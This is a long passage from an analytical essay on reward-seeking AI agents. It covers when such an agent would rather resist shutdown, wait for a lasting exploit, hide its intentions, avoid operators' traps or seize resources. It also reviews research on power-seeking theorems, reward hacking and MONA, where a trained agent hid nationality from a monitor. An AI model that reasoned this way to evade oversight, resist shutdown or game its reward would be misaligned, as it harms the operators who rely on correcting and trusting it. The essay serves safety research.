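Saklakov's results depend on the same condition. Making r negative is enough to produce a reward that favours shutdown, which he sets aside as a pathological exception. With r = −1 and no penalty for confrontation, staying under control is worth −50.25 and taking over is worth −99, so the AI would rather leave people in charge of the off switch.

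The zero point matters even when every reward is positive. In the break-even formula, w is the position of ordinary reward between shutdown and the maximum. Subtracting 0.25 from all rewards in the example leaves 0.25 for the job and 0.75 for the maximum, so w falls from one half to one third and the break-even probability falls from 0.455 to 0.30. The gap between the job and the exploit is unchanged, but the agent has less to lose. A designer who wants the agent to stay with the job should therefore consider how far ordinary reward lies above zero as well as how it compares with the alternatives. For a trained network, it isn't obvious where the zero lies, or whether the network represents shutdown as an outcome with any value.

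Martin and colleagues suggest using the effect as a safety device. Existing trip wires need a condition that the AI must not violate, and a clever AI might find a way round it. An agent with negative rewards would need no such condition, because it would have a built-in reason to destroy itself once it was competent enough. They call the proposal tentative and note that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and needs a relatively safe way to end itself. For example, an agent that wants to be off but can't reach the switch has a reason to misbehave until somebody turns it off.

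*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines a theorem by Thornley that doesn't use numerical rewards. The agent can leave an off button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. It prefers either what it expects if someone presses the button or what it expects otherwise. Under the theorem's assumptions, the agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and reliably seeks it if it prefers shutdown. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care which of the three actions it takes, apart from their results. A durable plan doesn't fit this model well, because an attempt to prevent shutdown can itself cause it, so an agent that prefers to keep running may still leave the button alone.

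The 2016 paper also shows that the longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that its current way of acting is safe, even if it has only been lucky. AIXI has to learn how dangerous its world is, and it can never learn from its own death. Its confidence covers only the actions it has taken, so it may go on believing that jumping off a cliff would kill it, because it has never jumped. By the same reasoning, an agent that has never tried an exploit can keep a high estimate of q indefinitely, while an agent that has got away with several will come to think exploits are safer than they are.

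Wyeth and Hutter question whether missing probability should be treated as death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, which a cautious agent would judge by the worst possibility. Subtracting 1 from every reward should then lower the worst possibility too, so the agent would no longer see the missing probability as a way out. They call their analysis exploratory and admit that nothing in their interpretation by itself justifies such pessimism. Even so, assigning missing probability a value of 0 is a modelling choice in the reward-seeker's case too.

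### Would an easy hack make the agent harmless?

Some people draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that a clever AI able to set its own reward to the maximum has no reason to do anything ambitious. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* reports a tongue-in-cheek version by the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who proposed that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function. The name comes from the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. The post presents Bach's tweet as an answer to Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the planet into paperclips. On that reading, the AI would foresee the difficulty of the task and change itself to stop caring about paperclips.

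The same page traces the idea to Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress*, in which smart machines look for a way out of their tasks. One kind of computer pretends to be stupid so that people will leave it alone permanently. It has to deal with the people who might put it back to work, a problem that Bach's slogan leaves out.

The slogan also depends on what "harder" means. One commenter on *The Lebowski Theorem*, an essay that tries to read the argument charitably, asks whether the argument assumes a lazy AI. A reward-maximiser avoids effort only if effort reduces its reward. In the illustrative example, a durable plan attempted at once is worth 50 steps of maximum reward and the temporary exploit is worth 4.8, so the exploit is the better choice only if the effort of the plan reduces the agent's reward by more than 45 such steps.

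According to the essay, most alignment researchers reject Bach's claim. They usually object that a chess-playing AI would understand that changing its count of victories doesn't win any games. That objection works for an agent with a goal in the world, but the essay argues on Bach's behalf that an AI rewarded according to the counter has no reason to care what the counter was supposed to measure.

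For a reward-seeker, the better objection is Bostrom's point that an addict still has to secure a supply of drugs. Another commenter on the essay points out that an AI that hacked its reward directly would be shut off within days, whereas one that built a second AI to look after its reward could stay at the maximum until the sun burned out. The easy hack satisfies the agent only if the agent is too short-sighted to care about being shut off, or if nobody is going to object to the hack.

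An agent that maximises reward has no reason to change its own forecast so that it predicts certain survival whatever it does. It would judge that change with its current forecast, which gives an engineer the same chance of arriving whether or not the agent expects one. Changing the reward signal is different because the current forecast does predict more reward from that change. An agent that didn't understand its own workings might still damage itself by accident, but that would be a malfunction, and its builders would probably fix it and try again.

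A narrower claim about safety concerns AIs that are not yet superintelligent. An AI has to pass through many weaker stages before it becomes very capable. If it learns to hack its reward at one of them, it may have no use for further intelligence, and its development may stall. Easy hacks would then limit how capable the AI becomes. This suggests that a moderate amount of safety work could be worse than very little, because closing off the easy hacks could let training continue until the AI was capable enough to find a hack that nobody could stop.

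A weak system can't protect a hacked signal against determined people, so the objection about shutdown doesn't refute this narrower claim. But the valve works only if the agent takes a hack that people notice. A system that can't foresee shutdown may well take one, and so may an impatient system (γ below 0.83 in the example). A patient agent with good foresight uses only hacks that people are slow to find, so the valve gives no warning about the agents that might prepare a durable plan.

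Keeping the valve open on purpose would also be hard. A system that hacks its reward doesn't do the work its developers want, so they have a commercial reason to close off easy hacks even if safety researchers leave those hacks alone. At best, the valve delays the arrival of more capable systems.

Recent events suggest that hacks by weaker systems can be harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In light of that incident, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes reward hacking as apparently the first observed class of misalignment that could be seriously dangerous. It distinguishes hacks that are an odd sequence of moves in one game from a general tendency to hack that carries over to new situations. Bach's slogan is about an AI that hacks its own reward function, but the easiest hack available to a real system may involve breaking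 into somebody else's computers.

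## Waiting for a lasting exploit and protecting it afterwards

In the example, the durable plan had a 50 per cent chance of success whenever the agent tried it, so waiting could not improve its odds. Similarly, the AI in Saklakov's model should confront its operators at once or never. He explains that this result depends on two simplifications, that confrontation always succeeds and that the losses from it never change. An agent that is still learning, or still gaining access to new systems, may expect better odds next month. It then has a reason to keep doing its job for now, even if it would rather attempt the plan than do the job forever.

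### When waiting pays

Let s be the plan's chance of success now and s′ its chance one step from now. An attempt now is worth s/(1−γ). An agent that waits collects w for one more step of ordinary work and, if nobody shuts it down first, makes its attempt at the next step. Waiting is therefore better when

w + γ(1−p)s′/(1−γ) > s/(1−γ)

With γ = 0.99, w = 0.5, p = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the agent does better to delay its attempt by one step if s′ exceeds 0.5005, an improvement of only 0.05 percentage points over s.

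If success is certain both now and later, the rule gives the same answer as Saklakov's. The agent then loses about 0.6 of a step's maximum reward for each step it delays. It loses 0.5 because the job yields only half the maximum, and 0.1 because someone might shut the agent down first. Saklakov's AI would also wait if the reward lost through confrontation were falling fast enough. With his values γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an AI that would lose 20 steps' reward by confronting now does better to wait if that loss will be below about 19.4 at the next step.

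The higher the agent's chance of success, the faster that chance must rise to justify further delay, because the agent has more to lose. At s = 0.9, the chance must rise by half a percentage point per step, about ten times as much as at s = 0.5. If it rises by 0.2 percentage points every step, the agent waits until it reaches about 63 per cent and then acts, although success would be nearly certain if the agent survived another 180 steps.

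Comparing only the next step can be misleading when the odds improve in jumps. An agent that expects access to a new computer network in 100 steps may see no improvement until then. In the example, it should still wait if that access will raise its chance of success from 50 per cent to more than about 59 per cent.

### Pressure to act early

Progress in AI doesn't necessarily improve a particular agent's odds of success. A company that has trained a better model often retires the old one, so progress may raise the successor's chance of success while increasing the old model's risk of shutdown. Better security can also make s′ lower than s, which gives an agent that would otherwise wait a reason to act before security improves.

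If p is 0.02 because a replacement is on its way, waiting is better only if s′ exceeds 0.510. The required improvement is then about one percentage point per step, twenty times what it was. The agent whose odds rise by 0.2 points per step would therefore act sooner, when its chance of success is about 23 per cent instead of 63 per cent.

In the extreme case, the agent knows that it will be shut down after the current step whatever it does. One more step of work is worth 0.5 and an attempt at the durable plan is worth 100 times its chance of success, so the attempt is better than working if that chance is above 0.5 per cent. The temporary exploit is worth 1, and the agent no longer has any later reward to lose by taking it, so it is the best option unless the durable plan has more than a 1 per cent chance of success. An agent with no workable plan should therefore take the exploit in its last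 step, even though it rejected it until then.

People may feel a similar pressure. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) draws on the idea from the theory of conflict that a side gaining power can't make credible promises, because it could break them once it is stronger. The side losing power may therefore do better to act early. Likewise, operators who expect an agent's odds to improve have a reason to switch it off early. If the agent foresees this, it has to assume a higher p, which weakens the case for waiting.

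This pressure makes it risky for operators to announce an agent's retirement well in advance, because the agent then has time to act on the news. Keeping the agent running is also risky, because its chances of achieving a lasting exploit may improve with time. Which is riskier depends on how close the agent is to a workable plan, which the operators are unlikely to know.

### What good behaviour can reveal

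Bengio and colleagues expect a waiting agent to hide its intentions and use the time to gain power. They suggest that tampering could yield so much more reward than ordinary work that the agent would pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion. The calculation supports this for a very patient agent. At γ = 0.9999 and the example's other values, 50 steps of work are worth about 24, and the attempt that follows is worth about 4,700. The agent would give up all 24 to raise its chance of success by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, so nearly all the value of doing good work would come from keeping the operators' trust.

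The moment when such an agent stops behaving well is usually called the *treacherous turn*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares the problem to *King Lear*, in which the king asks his daughters to declare their love before he divides his kingdom among them. While he still has a kingdom to give, a loving daughter and a greedy one both have a reason to say they love him.

Good behaviour can still rule out an agent that takes any exploit it finds. Suppose an operator thinks a new agent has a 50 per cent chance of being well behaved, a 40 per cent chance of being this impulsive kind, and a 10 per cent chance of waiting for a durable exploit. If the agent then leaves an easy exploit alone for a month, the operator can exclude the impulsive kind. The other two possibilities keep their ratio of five to one, so the chance that the agent is well behaved rises to 83 per cent and the chance that it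 is waiting rises to 17 per cent. Further months of good behaviour change neither figure unless the agent passes up an opportunity that a waiting agent would have taken.

Operators could create such an opportunity as a trap. Suppose the agent's plan would work 90 per cent of the time if the opportunity were genuine and never if it were a trap. The break-even probability in the example was 0.455, so the agent does better to decline if it thinks the chance of a trap is above about 49 per cent. Like the trip wires that Amodei and colleagues suggested, the trap catches only agents that mistake it for a genuine opportunity.

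In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) conclude that tests are unlikely to uncover these tendencies in agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. They propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and strictly control the resources needed to build them. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an article from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, where Cohen was a research fellow, describes a dilemma in testing. To find out whether a system would escape human control, testers may have to give it a chance to do so.

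Traps may deter an agent even if they don't catch it. If operators set one trap for every genuine opportunity and the agent can't tell them apart, its overall chance of success falls to 45 per cent, just below the break-even probability. At γ = 0.9999, the break-even probability is only about 4.5 per cent, so operators would need around 19 traps for each genuine opportunity. Operators don't need to find out what the agent is trying to get for this deterrent to work, but the traps must remain convincing as the agent gets better at spotting them.

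### Telling a waiting agent from a well-behaved one

A waiting agent behaves well to protect its future reward, so it should behave worse when it expects less of that reward. An agent that behaves well for other reasons should not change in this way.

Researchers have observed both patterns in games between language models. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models played ten-round games in which they could cooperate or defect. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9 per cent of the time in the first round and more than 54 per cent of the time in every round up to the ninth, but it never cooperated in the tenth. Human players typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games.

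*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes games with no fixed last round, in which the researchers varied the chance that the game would end after each round. When they raised it to 75 per cent, a Gemini model defected unconditionally and an OpenAI model cooperated unconditionally. Defecting in such a game isn't evidence of a hidden plan, and the OpenAI model may have played badly. But the results show that cooperation over many rounds is a poor guide to what a system will do once the game is likely to end soon.

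The equivalent test for the invoice agent would be to tell it that today is its last day. If it pursues reward and has no workable plan, it should edit the score file. Leaving the file alone would count against the idea that it was only waiting, provided it believed the announcement. In the example, the agent must be about 99 per cent sure that today is its last day for the edit to be worthwhile, because it gains 0.5 from the edit if the announcement is true but loses future reward worth about 45 if the announcement is false and the edit gets it shut down.

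A waiting agent also has to look for its opportunity, and the search may expose it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that this search is harder than deciding to behave well during training, at least for models that are only somewhat more capable than people. An agent that checks for ways out while people monitor it and set traps can easily do something that reveals its intentions. Unexplained interest in its own off switch would be much better evidence of whether it is waiting for an exploit than a clean record of processing invoices.

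Researchers could also study the agent's internal processes. Bengio and colleagues think such methods may detect deception, but caution that they cannot certify its absence. They also worry that if developers keep discarding or retraining the systems they catch, without removing the goals that make deception useful, they may select systems that are better at hiding it.

The waiting hypothesis risks becoming unfalsifiable, because someone who believes it can explain every test the agent passes by saying that the agent recognised the test. If believers always say this, they can learn nothing from the agent's behaviour unless it attempts a takeover, and they have no grounds for suspecting this agent more than any other.

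But the explanation assumes that the agent can distinguish tests from real work, and researchers can test that ability separately. A system that does no better than chance can't save its good behaviour for tests, so its clean results are meaningful. The hypothesis also makes predictions if its supporters specify in advance how patient the agent is, what it knows and which odds it would accept. For example, an agent with γ = 0.9999 and a daily shutdown risk of 1 in 1,000 should not keep passing up what it believes to be a 30 per cent chance of permanent success unless it expects its odds to improve quickly.

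This defence of testing is weakest for the agents that Cohen and colleagues describe, because an agent that plans far better than people might deliberately fail a test of its ability to recognise tests. In their abstract, they refer to "AI systems that cannot be safely tested". If they are right, developers could not get the assurance they need before building such a system. This is a reason for caution about that class of systems, but not a reason to think that any existing system is waiting for a lasting exploit.

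### How much protection is worth

A successful attempt gives the agent the maximum reward but may leave some risk of losing it. Someone could recapture the computer, or a part could fail. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter argue that their agent with the magic box, once it controls what its camera sees, could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. People would then be competing with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth. According to University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, losing that competition would leave no energy for things like growing food.

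Whether the agent would go that far depends on how much it gains from reducing the risk further. With a remaining risk of ε per step, the maximum reward is worth 1/(1−γ(1−ε)).

| Remaining risk per step (ε) | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9 | 9,091 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99 | 9,901 |
| None | 100 | 10,000 |

Cutting the risk of losing the exploit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 nearly doubles the exploit's value to the more patient agent. The less patient agent gains less than one step's reward from the same reduction, and even eliminating the risk would gain it only one step's reward.

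Even a tiny gain is enough reason to take more energy if the agent gives up nothing to get it. Its reward is already at the maximum, so it has no competing use for the energy, which is why Cohen and Hutter's claim is so sweeping. But seizing power stations may carry a one-off risk of shutdown. For the first tenfold cut in ε, the γ = 0.99 agent should accept a risk of at most 0.9 per cent, and the γ = 0.9999 agent should accept up to 45 per cent. For the next tenfold cut, these limits fall to about 0.09 per cent and 8 per cent.

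An agent that people can still fight may therefore do better to stop well short of taking all the energy. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can gain enough power and that sufficiently advanced agents would beat people in direct competition. Expansion then carries little risk, which makes their conclusion much more plausible. Their conclusion also requires that additional energy keep making the agent safer, which isn't obvious. Larger defenses have more parts that can fail, and the agent might do better to store energy for later repairs. Storing it wouldn't help people, who would still lose that energy.

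They also describe the agent as trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 "forevermore", which is more demanding than maximising a discounted return. If the risk of losing the signal stays constant at each step, however small, the probability of never losing it is zero. The agent can raise that probability above zero only by making the risk keep falling, so it always has more to do. With a discounted return, this endless work would matter little, because losses in the very distant future hardly count.

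### Does avoiding shutdown mean disempowering people?

The best-known mathematical support for the idea that agents seek power is a theorem by Turner et al. (2021). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the theorem and disputes what people infer from it. The theorem applies to agents that move between a finite number of states and get a reward in each. It is about how many ways of assigning the rewards to the states make one choice better than another.

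For example, an agent might have a choice between a shutdown state, which it can never leave, and a room with two states, either of which it can reach and stay in. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. A sufficiently patient agent goes to the state with reward 3, so it chooses shutdown in two of the six cases and the room in the other four. If the room had 100 such states and every state had a different reward, the agent would choose shutdown in one case out of 101.

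Turner and co-authors prove a general version of this. Suppose two choices lead to separate sets of states, and the futures available in the larger set include a relabelled copy of those in the smaller one. Then at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, whatever the discount factor. Since a permanently shut-down agent has only one future, at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutting down.

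The invoice agent's positive rewards already give it a reason to avoid shutdown, so the theorem is more useful for agents that pursue something other than reward. It suggests that many of them would also have a reason to avoid shutdown. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues informally that if a person can think of switching such an agent off, an agent smarter than any person will think of it too and prepare for it.

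Neither the theorem nor this argument shows that the agent would disempower people. Turner and co-authors conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad objects that a reason to keep one's options open is much weaker than a reason to take permanent control of humanity. He points out that he would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

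Thorstad's next objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent might count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this reply abandons the method of counting states, on which the original conclusion about shutdown depends.

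The reward-seeker illustrates that reply. If Dreamland gives no reward, the agent will avoid it no matter how many states Dreamland has. If Dreamland gives the maximum reward, the agent will want to go there, but a real Dreamland would run on a computer that people could unplug, so the agent would still have a reason to protect it. Thorstad's version removes that reason by making Dreamland permanent.

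Finally, Thorstad argues that the number of ways an agent's values could be rearranged is little evidence of which values it is likely to have. Most rearrangements of his own values would make him rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He expects capable systems to learn human morality reasonably well. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model had learned what people object to, but an agent waiting for a lasting exploit would have learned that too and would give the same answer.

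His objection to counting is good, but it is weak when we already assume that the agent pursues reward. The dispute about such an agent is whether training would produce it. His distinction between avoiding shutdown and disempowering people still matters, because even an agent that cares only about reward would not disempower people unless that were the best way to protect its reward.

### Cheaper routes to security

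An agent that disempowered people to become secure could harm itself. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI would depend on human industry for energy and hardware, and on people for physical work until robots match them in dexterity and number. An agent that removed the people who repair its power supply would raise its own ε.

The agent might ask for protection instead. A guarantee against shutdown would make ordinary work more valuable to it. Such a guarantee raises the break-even chance of success for a durable plan from 45.5 to 50 per cent at γ = 0.99, and from about 4.5 to 50 per cent at γ = 0.9999, so the most patient agents would change their plans most. Mohseni cites a related proposal by Salib and Goldstein to give AIs the right to own property and make contracts, so that trade with people benefits both sides. But a guarantee requires the operators to give up the ability to shut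 down an agent they may have misjudged, and the agent must believe that they won't go back on their promise.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy*, by Alexey Potapov, proposes a way for an AI to become secure without such a promise. The AI cooperates with people while it needs their factories and uses that time to build an industrial base in space, for example on Mars. The base imports precision parts from Earth at first, then gradually makes more of them itself. The risk of shutdown falls as the AI depends less on people. An early conflict would cut off the supplies it needs most. Potapov argues that patience, which makes confrontation attractive in Saklakov's model, can therefore also be a reason to cooperate.

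Potapov's argument is qualitative, and a rough calculation suggests that it works only if the AI is already fairly safe from shutdown. He expects the AI's base to become independent in several decades to a century. Suppose this takes 50 years, with one step per day, γ = 0.9999 and w = 0.5, and that the AI then gets the maximum reward with no risk. If the daily risk of shutdown until then is 1 in 1,000, the AI will almost certainly be shut down first. The prospect of independence therefore makes no noticeable difference, and the AI would still attempt a durable plan with a 5 per cent chance of success. If the daily risk is 1 in 100,000, the prospect raises the chance of success at which a durable plan becomes worth attempting from about 45 to 53 per cent. A risk that fell gradually, as Potapov expects, would make waiting more attractive, but the AI would still have to survive the early years.

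A reward-seeker that built a factory on Mars would also have to protect its score on a computer in California, by moving the reward signal or gaining control of the computer. If it can do either without anyone stopping it, it may not need to go to Mars.

Potapov accepts that people might be unable to commit to lasting cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to prove it won't take over if it gets the chance. Mohseni raises a deeper problem that arises once the AI no longer needs people. In his model, people remain at least as well off as before AI only if they have leverage over the AI or the AI cares enough about them. Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, so that people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about them can gain by leaving them that tenth only if losing their help would cut its output by more than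 a tenth. Once it doesn't need their help, they can keep that share only if they can destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce.

Becoming independent therefore makes the AI more secure, because people lose the leverage over it that protected them. Potapov replies that independence also removes much of the AI's motive for conflict, because it no longer needs Earth's resources or fears the people who control them. Mohseni mentions a similar argument Barnett made in 2024, that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them.

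Whether a reward-seeker would go to war with people depends on how much risk they still pose to its reward signal once the signal is out of their immediate reach. They might, for instance, build another AI that could attack it. If that risk is 1 in 10,000 per step and there is no other danger, removing it is worth only about one step's reward to an agent with γ = 0.99, so even a small chance of losing a war would be enough reason to leave people alone. At γ = 0.9999, removing the same risk doubles the agent's expected discounted reward, so it would go to war at almost any chance of winning above one half.

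## How far ahead trained agents are made to care

An agent with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9999 may go to war over a risk that an agent with γ = 0.99 would ignore, so it matters a lot how patient trained agents are. Developers choose γ when they train an agent, but that choice doesn't settle how far ahead the agent will look after training.

### What training counts

Training doesn't count reward that comes after the episode, so it can encourage an exploit that a patient agent would reject. Suppose developers train the invoice agent in episodes of one working day. If the agent edits its score file at four in the afternoon, that day's total includes the 10 it wrote in. An engineer switches the agent off the next morning, but the reward it loses would have come on later days, so training still reinforces the edit.

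*Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that are easy to confuse. The *intuitive episode* is the stretch of activity that developers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivised episode* is the period over which an action's consequences can affect how training changes the agent. If training runs from the start of January to the end of June, the incentivised episode may be far shorter than six months, but it can't be longer, because events after June can't affect the training.

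When developers revise rewards after the fact, training can respond to consequences that appear long after a task ends. Developers might score an hour's work at once, then correct the score over the following year as the results become clear. An agent that cares only about its score for that hour would then have a reason to control the scoring for the whole year.

### Patience is not the same as ability

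A trained agent may care about outcomes further in the future than its discount factor and episode length would suggest. *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, if that goal leads to the same behaviour during training. Similarly, evolution produced some people who worry about the next trillion years, although it has been running for only a few billion.

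The length of task an agent can complete is also different from how far ahead it cares about reward. A Go program can play well through a game of 200 moves without giving any weight to the next game. Similarly, an agent that can finish a month-long software project may aim only at passing the final check. Its success shows that it can keep track of distant consequences, which supports the premise that it could foresee shutdown, but not that it gives any weight to reward after the final check. Developers may well use long episodes to teach long tasks, so the ability is weak evidence of a long horizon. A much better test would be to give the agent a choice between some reward now and more reward after the project ends.

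Reward-seeking agents could differ in how far ahead they care. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that care about the return on a single action instead of the whole episode. In typical cases they would behave the same way as agents that care about the whole episode and be just as useful, but they might be less likely to take over. Developers therefore could not tell from typical behaviour which kind they had trained.

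### The quick exploit returns

An agent that cares about nothing beyond the episode still has reasons to misbehave. Take the earlier example, in which the job gives 0.5 per step with a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown, and the temporary exploit gives 1 with a 20 per cent risk. Let the agent count every step of the episode equally, and let V(k) be the most it can expect to earn when k steps remain. With only these two options,

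V(k) = the larger of 1 + 0.8 × V(k−1) and 0.5 + 0.999 × V(k−1)

The first expression is larger when V(k−1) is below about 2.5. Since V(1) = 1, V(2) = 1.8, V(3) = 2.44 and V(4) = 2.95, the agent does the task as intended until four steps remain and then takes the exploit. If the whole episode is four steps long, it takes the exploit at the first step. Similarly, an agent with γ below the break-even value of 0.83 takes the exploit because it has too little future reward to lose.

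A plan for a lasting exploit is worthless in a 50-step episode if it takes 50 steps to prepare, because no time remains to benefit from it. In a 1,000-step episode, the same plan with a 50 per cent chance of success is worth about 476, against about 317 for working and then taking the temporary exploit at the end. Shortening the horizon therefore replaces a rare, lasting failure with frequent small ones, which is usually better because small failures are easier to correct. But a sufficiently capable agent might need only minutes to seize control of its scoring, and then even a short episode would leave it time to benefit.

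### Goals that outlast the episode

Training on longer episodes is the most direct way to make an agent care about the more distant future, but an agent's goal can also generalise past the episode. An agent that wants as much reward as possible in this episode will act the same as one that wants as much reward as possible overall, if neither ever has a chance to give up reward in one episode for more in another. The coin game was ambiguous in the same way.

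*Scheming AIs* offers several reasons to expect longer-term goals. Goals don't come with time limits by default, so a model that has five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care afterwards whether anyone solves it. A model may also measure time in steps rather than days. If it learns to finish tasks within 100 clicks, and the user goes away for a month after the fiftieth, its concern for the task presumably spans that month. Finally, a model that starts with a mix of habits and impulses might later reflect on them and settle on a more coherent goal with no time limit. *Scheming AIs* also gives a reason to doubt this last possibility, which is that many people reflect carefully on their goals and still choose short-term ones.

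However, training never directly rewards an agent for caring about what happens after the episode, and it penalises this concern whenever it reduces reward within the episode. If the maths model spent its five minutes writing a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score nothing, even if the letter were the best way to get the problem solved eventually. Developers can also apply this pressure deliberately, for example by repeatedly offering an agent 1 point now or 5 points in the next episode and training it to take the 1.

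This works best before the agent understands that it is in training. Afterwards, an agent that wants the 5 points later may take the 1 point now because it expects developers to retrain an agent that waits. Patient and impatient agents then make the same choice. *Scheming AIs* also considers the possibility that training favours distant goals because they give a model a motive to perform well now and so keep its goals intact. Such a model may value reward only as a means, in which case its long-term plan would secure something other than reward.

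### Selection across episodes

Training can also favour patient behaviour when its designers have set γ to 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with very simple learners. In one test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on its current action and its previous one:

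| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. With γ = 0, the later loss shouldn't count, so the learner should defect, and learners trained in the plain way almost always did.

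Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners in large populations often cooperated, even though each still had a γ of 0. A learner that had cooperated at the previous step tended to have a higher reward when the algorithm compared them, so the algorithm copied it more often.

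The effect appeared even when the algorithm compared scores after every step, so a longer timescale can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the cause was a correlation between cooperating and reward, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too and therefore gets more. They tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it, using γ = 0 and no population. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In another set of five, which *Scheming AIs* reprints, two learners did so.

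Their remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners around between copies of the environment, so that a different learner receives the benefit of each act of cooperation. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of plain training, though it remained as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and a comparison after every step. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training improved predictions of what users would click but also changed the users' interests and drove some types of user away faster. (The simulation assumed that recommendations change users; the experiment tested whether the training method would increase the change.)

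These learners had no foresight. In the dilemma, each learner's whole policy was one number that set its probability of defecting, so what spread through the population was a habit that led to more reward later. The results don't show how a capable planner would come to care about later reward, but they show that setting γ to 0 in the code doesn't guarantee that training ignores it. Developers who choose between training methods by their long-run results add a weak selection pressure of the same kind. *Scheming AIs* predicts that such outer layers of selection will generally be much weaker than the direct updates to each model.

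### Keeping the horizon short on purpose

An agent trained with γ = 0 gets no credit for preparatory work, which makes it a poor choice for long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, keep the short horizon and get the foresight from somewhere else. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step earns

immediate reward + overseer's approval

where the approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be later on. Training makes the step more or less likely on the basis of this sum alone, whatever happens at later steps.

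Suppose the invoice agent asks on Monday for write access to its score file and uses it on Tuesday. Ordinary training over a two-day episode gives Monday's request credit for Tuesday's 10 points. Under MONA the request earns only the overseer's approval. An overseer who can't see what the request is for will presumably rate it below checking invoices, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the plot to discourage it. MONA is meant to prevent only *multi-step* reward hacking, in which no single step would have been enough. It isn't designed to stop the edit itself, which takes one step and earns the points immediately.

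Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. A second model rated the tests for correctness but was not told to check how much they covered. Ordinary training taught the agent to write correct but trivial tests. If the program had to count something in a list, for instance, the test might use only an empty list, and code that always returned 0 would pass. The MONA agent got less reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate, thorough tests.

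In the second environment, the agent had to summarise each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from its own summary. The environment was designed so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The agent given ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor looking for mentions of nationality caught almost nothing. The MONA agent performed about as well as an agent can without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its results.

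The third environment was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that covers the camera with one block can score twice. Agents with longer horizons did this, but the fully short-sighted agent didn't. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without using the hack.

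The programming result needs some qualification, because the team told the model to write incorrect solutions. It was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it. Co-author David Lindner also said in a podcast interview with Filan (2025) that the model rating the tests was probably somewhat biased towards thorough ones, and that this was probably the main reason the MONA agent avoided trivial tests. The team didn't try rewarding correctness alone. Ordinary training produced the hack with the same rating model, so the horizon did make a difference, but MONA still needed an overseer with at least a slight preference for good preparation.

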